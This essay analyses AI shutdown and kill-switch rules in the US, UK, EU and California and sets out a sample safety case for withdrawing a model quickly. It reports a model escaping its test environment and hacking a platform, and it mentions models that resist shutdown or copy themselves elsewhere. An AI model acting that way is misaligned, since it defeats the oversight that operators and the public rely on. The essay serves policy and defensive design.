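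After a serious incident, DHS could order a company to use any of the four capabilities. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the model did), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime.

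The bill requires a company to preserve the weights of the model that caused the trouble, but it doesn't require the company to keep an older model it could return to. The duty to preserve telemetry could conflict with a fast shutdown. For example, engineers who stop a model by wiping its servers could destroy the telemetry, so they would need to know in advance where it is stored.

The four capabilities do not have to be independent of the systems that might fail, and companies do not have to practise using them. A company whose only switch runs through one control plane would comply as long as that control plane was working. DHS could perhaps close this gap in its rules, since a duty to "maintain" a capability can reasonably include maintaining it during an outage. The department would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and these could cover drills.

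Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. But a violation that results from a "technical defect" would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This seems to cover a kill switch that fails in a real emergency because of a dependency nobody had noticed. A company that took ten days to obey a shutdown order because of such a defect could avoid up to $200 million in penalties. The exemption makes sense for defects that a company finds in its own drills, because it rewards looking for them, but much less sense for a defect that first appears after the government has ordered a shutdown.

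The definition of an incident leaves another gap because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the July 2026 breach that Lieu's office says it addresses, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

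At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus in the new Congress, also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of 2026.

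### The British proposal for data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a shutdown power and includes drills. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the campaign group worked with him on it. Sobel told the House of Commons on 2 June 2026 that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

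The UK Parliament clause *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems deployed there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, provide secure channels for the minister's orders, and hold regular exercises to check that they could receive and carry out an order. After a shutdown, they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

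Unlike the American bill, the British clause gives the switch to the data centre operator, who can cut the power without the AI developer's login system, flag service or deployment system. This stop therefore passes the overlap test for a fault in any of them. But it is crude, because cutting the power to a building would disconnect every other customer in it. A model that also runs in Ireland or Virginia would keep answering British users from there.

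The exercises would improve on the American text, but the clause does not require operators to turn off their normal network or login first. An operator could pass every exercise while the order still arrives by ordinary email and the technician's badge still works. The "secure" channel might also run over the same cables as the normal network, as Rogers' management network did.

The Commons does not seem to have adopted Sobel's version. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government put forward its own clause in October. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, which is different from a power to stop them.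 The bill was back in the Commons on 24 November, when MPs voted on a change to one of the Lords' amendments (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026). It is unclear whether any shutdown power survived.

### Europe, California and NIST

The EU's AI Act sets some of its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Ordinary chatbots usually don't count as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the person overseeing it interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". This is stricter than the American bill in one respect, because a stop that leaves equipment or people in danger would not comply.

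Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its surroundings. Technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is an optional way to achieve this. A regulator could reasonably argue that the stop button is part of the system and must therefore survive faults too, but a company could equally argue that the article is about keeping the system running. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

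General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under a separate part of the Act. Their developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model where necessary if its risks become unacceptable. The Code does not set a deadline for completing a withdrawal or require a method that works during an outage.

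In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training a very large model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown," but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require a shutdown capability.

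The state may now go further, having published recommendations for mandatory safety standards in November 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses them alongside federal proposals for emergency shutdowns. It argues that authorising a shutdown is easier than working out what evidence should trigger one and trying the procedure in advance.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Item Manage 2.4 calls for organisations to have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that do not perform as intended. An accompanying playbook suggests regularly reviewing plans for redundant or backup systems. Those backups are meant to keep the business running after staff have switched off the AI system, and do not help staff whose off switch has failed.

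### The separation rule for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 12 requires firms that restore backup data using their own systems to use systems that are "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT [information and communication technology] system". Central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, must also have a second site far enough from the first that the same event would not affect both.

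DORA also requires firms to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. Article 11 requires them to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. This schedule suits recovery paths because they can stop working as systems change.

A firm could comply with the separation rule and still be locked out. The rule requires the firm to restore its data on a system separate from the source system. If administrators reach both through the same single sign-on, a login failure blocks the restoration. A strict supervisor might decide that a shared login means the two systems are not "logically" segregated, but the article does not mention logins, DNS or staff access. The rule also applies only when a firm restores data on its own systems, so it does not directly cover restoration on a cloud provider's machines.

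A similar rule would require the hypothetical chatbot company to load its old model on servers outside the failed cluster. That would help in an outage like OpenAI's in December 2024, but the company would also have to pay for spare accelerators, which cost far more than the ordinary servers a bank might keep for this purpose. Machinery and chemical plant standards, which separate a safety stop from ordinary controls, are perhaps a better model for the kill switch, since stopping harm requires much less equipment than restoring service.

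### What AI developers promise in writing

Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. It commits the company to having an incident response plan and teams that "mitigate and contain" incidents, with a review afterwards if needed. It does not commit the company to withdrawing a model within a particular time, keeping an earlier version ready or maintaining a recovery path separate from its normal systems. OpenAI evidently does not think that SB 53 or the EU Code requires these measures.

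OpenAI's systems may do more than its formal commitments require. Its Control Room halts research models if the stop system fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. But OpenAI's May 2026 framework contains neither measure, so the company could probably weaken them without violating it.

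*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for them, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines treat full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because it is harder to argue rigorously for the safety of AI models than for that of aircraft or nuclear plants.

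Under one of the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it within a set time. This would work even if some of the repair systems had failed, such as when the engineer on call could not log in or never received the alert. But if the monitoring crashed before raising an alert, the run would continue. Developers could cover that case by having the monitoring send a regular signal and treating a missing signal as an alert.

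Another guideline affects which version is safe to restore. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects. Suppose the chatbot company withdraws a bad model and plans to replace it with a smaller one trained on the bad model's answers. The replacement may have inherited the fault, even though it has never caused an incident. Developers should therefore store each known-good version with a record of the models that helped train it.

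The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with its operators' ability to shut it down. It also uses safety cases to review models before release. Anthropic's framework for SB 53, published in December 2025, covers the company's response to safety incidents. Neither company seems to have committed to withdrawing a model within a set time, or to keeping a way to do so without relying on the company's normal systems.

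### A safety case for withdrawing a model

The chatbot company could make such a commitment by claiming that it can withdraw its model from all users within 30 minutes of deciding to consult the person in charge, at any hour and under any fault on a published list. It would need a chain of smaller claims to support this one.

| Subclaim | Time allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority to withdraw the model answers a call and approves | 10 minutes | Unannounced calls at night and on holidays |
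| An engineer gets access to the gateways | 10 minutes | Emergency logins with single sign-on turned off |
| The "off" setting reaches every gateway | 5 minutes | A drill without the flag service, with a confirmation from each gateway |
| The gateways stop passing messages to the model | 1 minute | Tests on a few users for each kind of model |
| Users have no other route to the model | Checked in advance | A list of all machines that have loaded the weights, compared with network traffic |

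The four times add up to 26 minutes, which leaves 4 minutes to spare. These times should come from the slowest drills, because the company would fairly often exceed a total based on averages.

The last subclaim is easy to forget. Switching off the gateways would not stop a business customer who reaches the model through a cloud partner that has its own copy, or an overnight job that calls the model servers directly.

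Each step also has to be more reliable than the withdrawal as a whole. If each of the four timed steps succeeds in 95% of emergencies, and their failures are unrelated, all four succeed in only about 81% (0.95⁴). For the withdrawal to work 95% of the time, each step has to succeed in nearly 99% of emergencies.

Suppose the company pages its staff through an internet calling service that runs in the same cloud region as its flag service. The night-time calls went well because the region was working, and the drill without the flag service went well because the engineers were already at their desks. Then the region fails while the chatbot is giving dangerous advice. An engineer could still edit the file on each gateway, as the company planned, but the calling service has failed too, so nobody's phone rings. The company misses its 30-minute deadline even though every test result in the table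 was accurate. FireHydrant's customers had a milder version of this problem in October 2025, when a feature-flag outage stopped them from paging colleagues by hand.

The overlap test shows what went wrong. If the steps need the sets of components N₁, N₂ and so on up to Nₖ, the withdrawal works under fault f only if

(N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ) ∩ D(f) = ∅

so the fault must leave every component of every step working. Testing each step under a different fault does not establish this. The company has to run the whole sequence with one fault in place from the first phone call to the last gateway's confirmation, and then repeat it for the next fault on the list.

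A second person might have spotted the calling service on paper. OpenAI's guidelines require another team member to write a dissent report looking for flaws in each safety case, and the training team must respond, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* from 华尔街见闻. For a withdrawal claim, that person would be most useful in asking which systems each step depends on. The guidelines also require a plan to pause all affected training runs if a newly discovered problem invalidates the safety case. If the problem is in the stop system itself, staff should pause the runs immediately, while that system still works.

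Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises serious objections to relying on safety cases in general. He argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors will have to make unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may be weaker than expected.

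A withdrawal claim is less exposed to the first objection because it concerns logins, phones and servers, which an auditor can test by ordering a drill and timing it. The claim covers how quickly a model can be withdrawn, but not how quickly it must be. In Westover's comparison, these are the brakes and the distance to the cliff. A 30-minute withdrawal is fast enough for a chatbot that flatters its users, but much too slow for an agent that can copy itself to another company's servers in five minutes.

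### How detailed the rules should be

Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and let agencies implement them, because specific requirements in a statute could need revision as technology changes. This is a good argument against writing a particular design into law. A statute requiring every model to have a stop command, for example, would have favoured a weaker design than expiring permissions. Canada's telephone companies have made a similar argument for rules that specify outcomes.

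Uniform designs also create a shared risk. If a regulator required every developer to install the same approved shutdown system, one faulty update could disable every developer's kill switch, or trigger them all. A channel through which a government can order shutdowns would attract attackers because compromising it could have the same effect.

The case for more detailed rules is that companies have often been wrong about their own recovery paths. Facebook had an out-of-band network and Rogers had a management network, but neither worked when engineers needed it. Both companies would have met a rule that only required them to have such a network. A written submission on the cyber security bill, published by UK Parliament, criticised the bill for not even requiring operators to have the technical capability to disable compromised AI systems. Developers also bear only part of the harm when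 a dangerous model stays online, so they may spend less on a backup than users would want.

It is probably better for regulators to specify the test and leave the design to developers. A regulator could require each large developer to state how quickly it can withdraw a model and under which faults, to prove it in an unannounced drill every year and after major changes, and to report the slowest result. Developers might meet this requirement with permissions that expire or a technician who disconnects the power. Publishing the details could help attackers, but developers could report them confidentially, and the American bill already exempts such information from public disclosure.

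The British clause already includes regular exercises, and DORA already requires separation. One more sentence would be enough to require operators to hold the exercises with their normal network and login system turned off.
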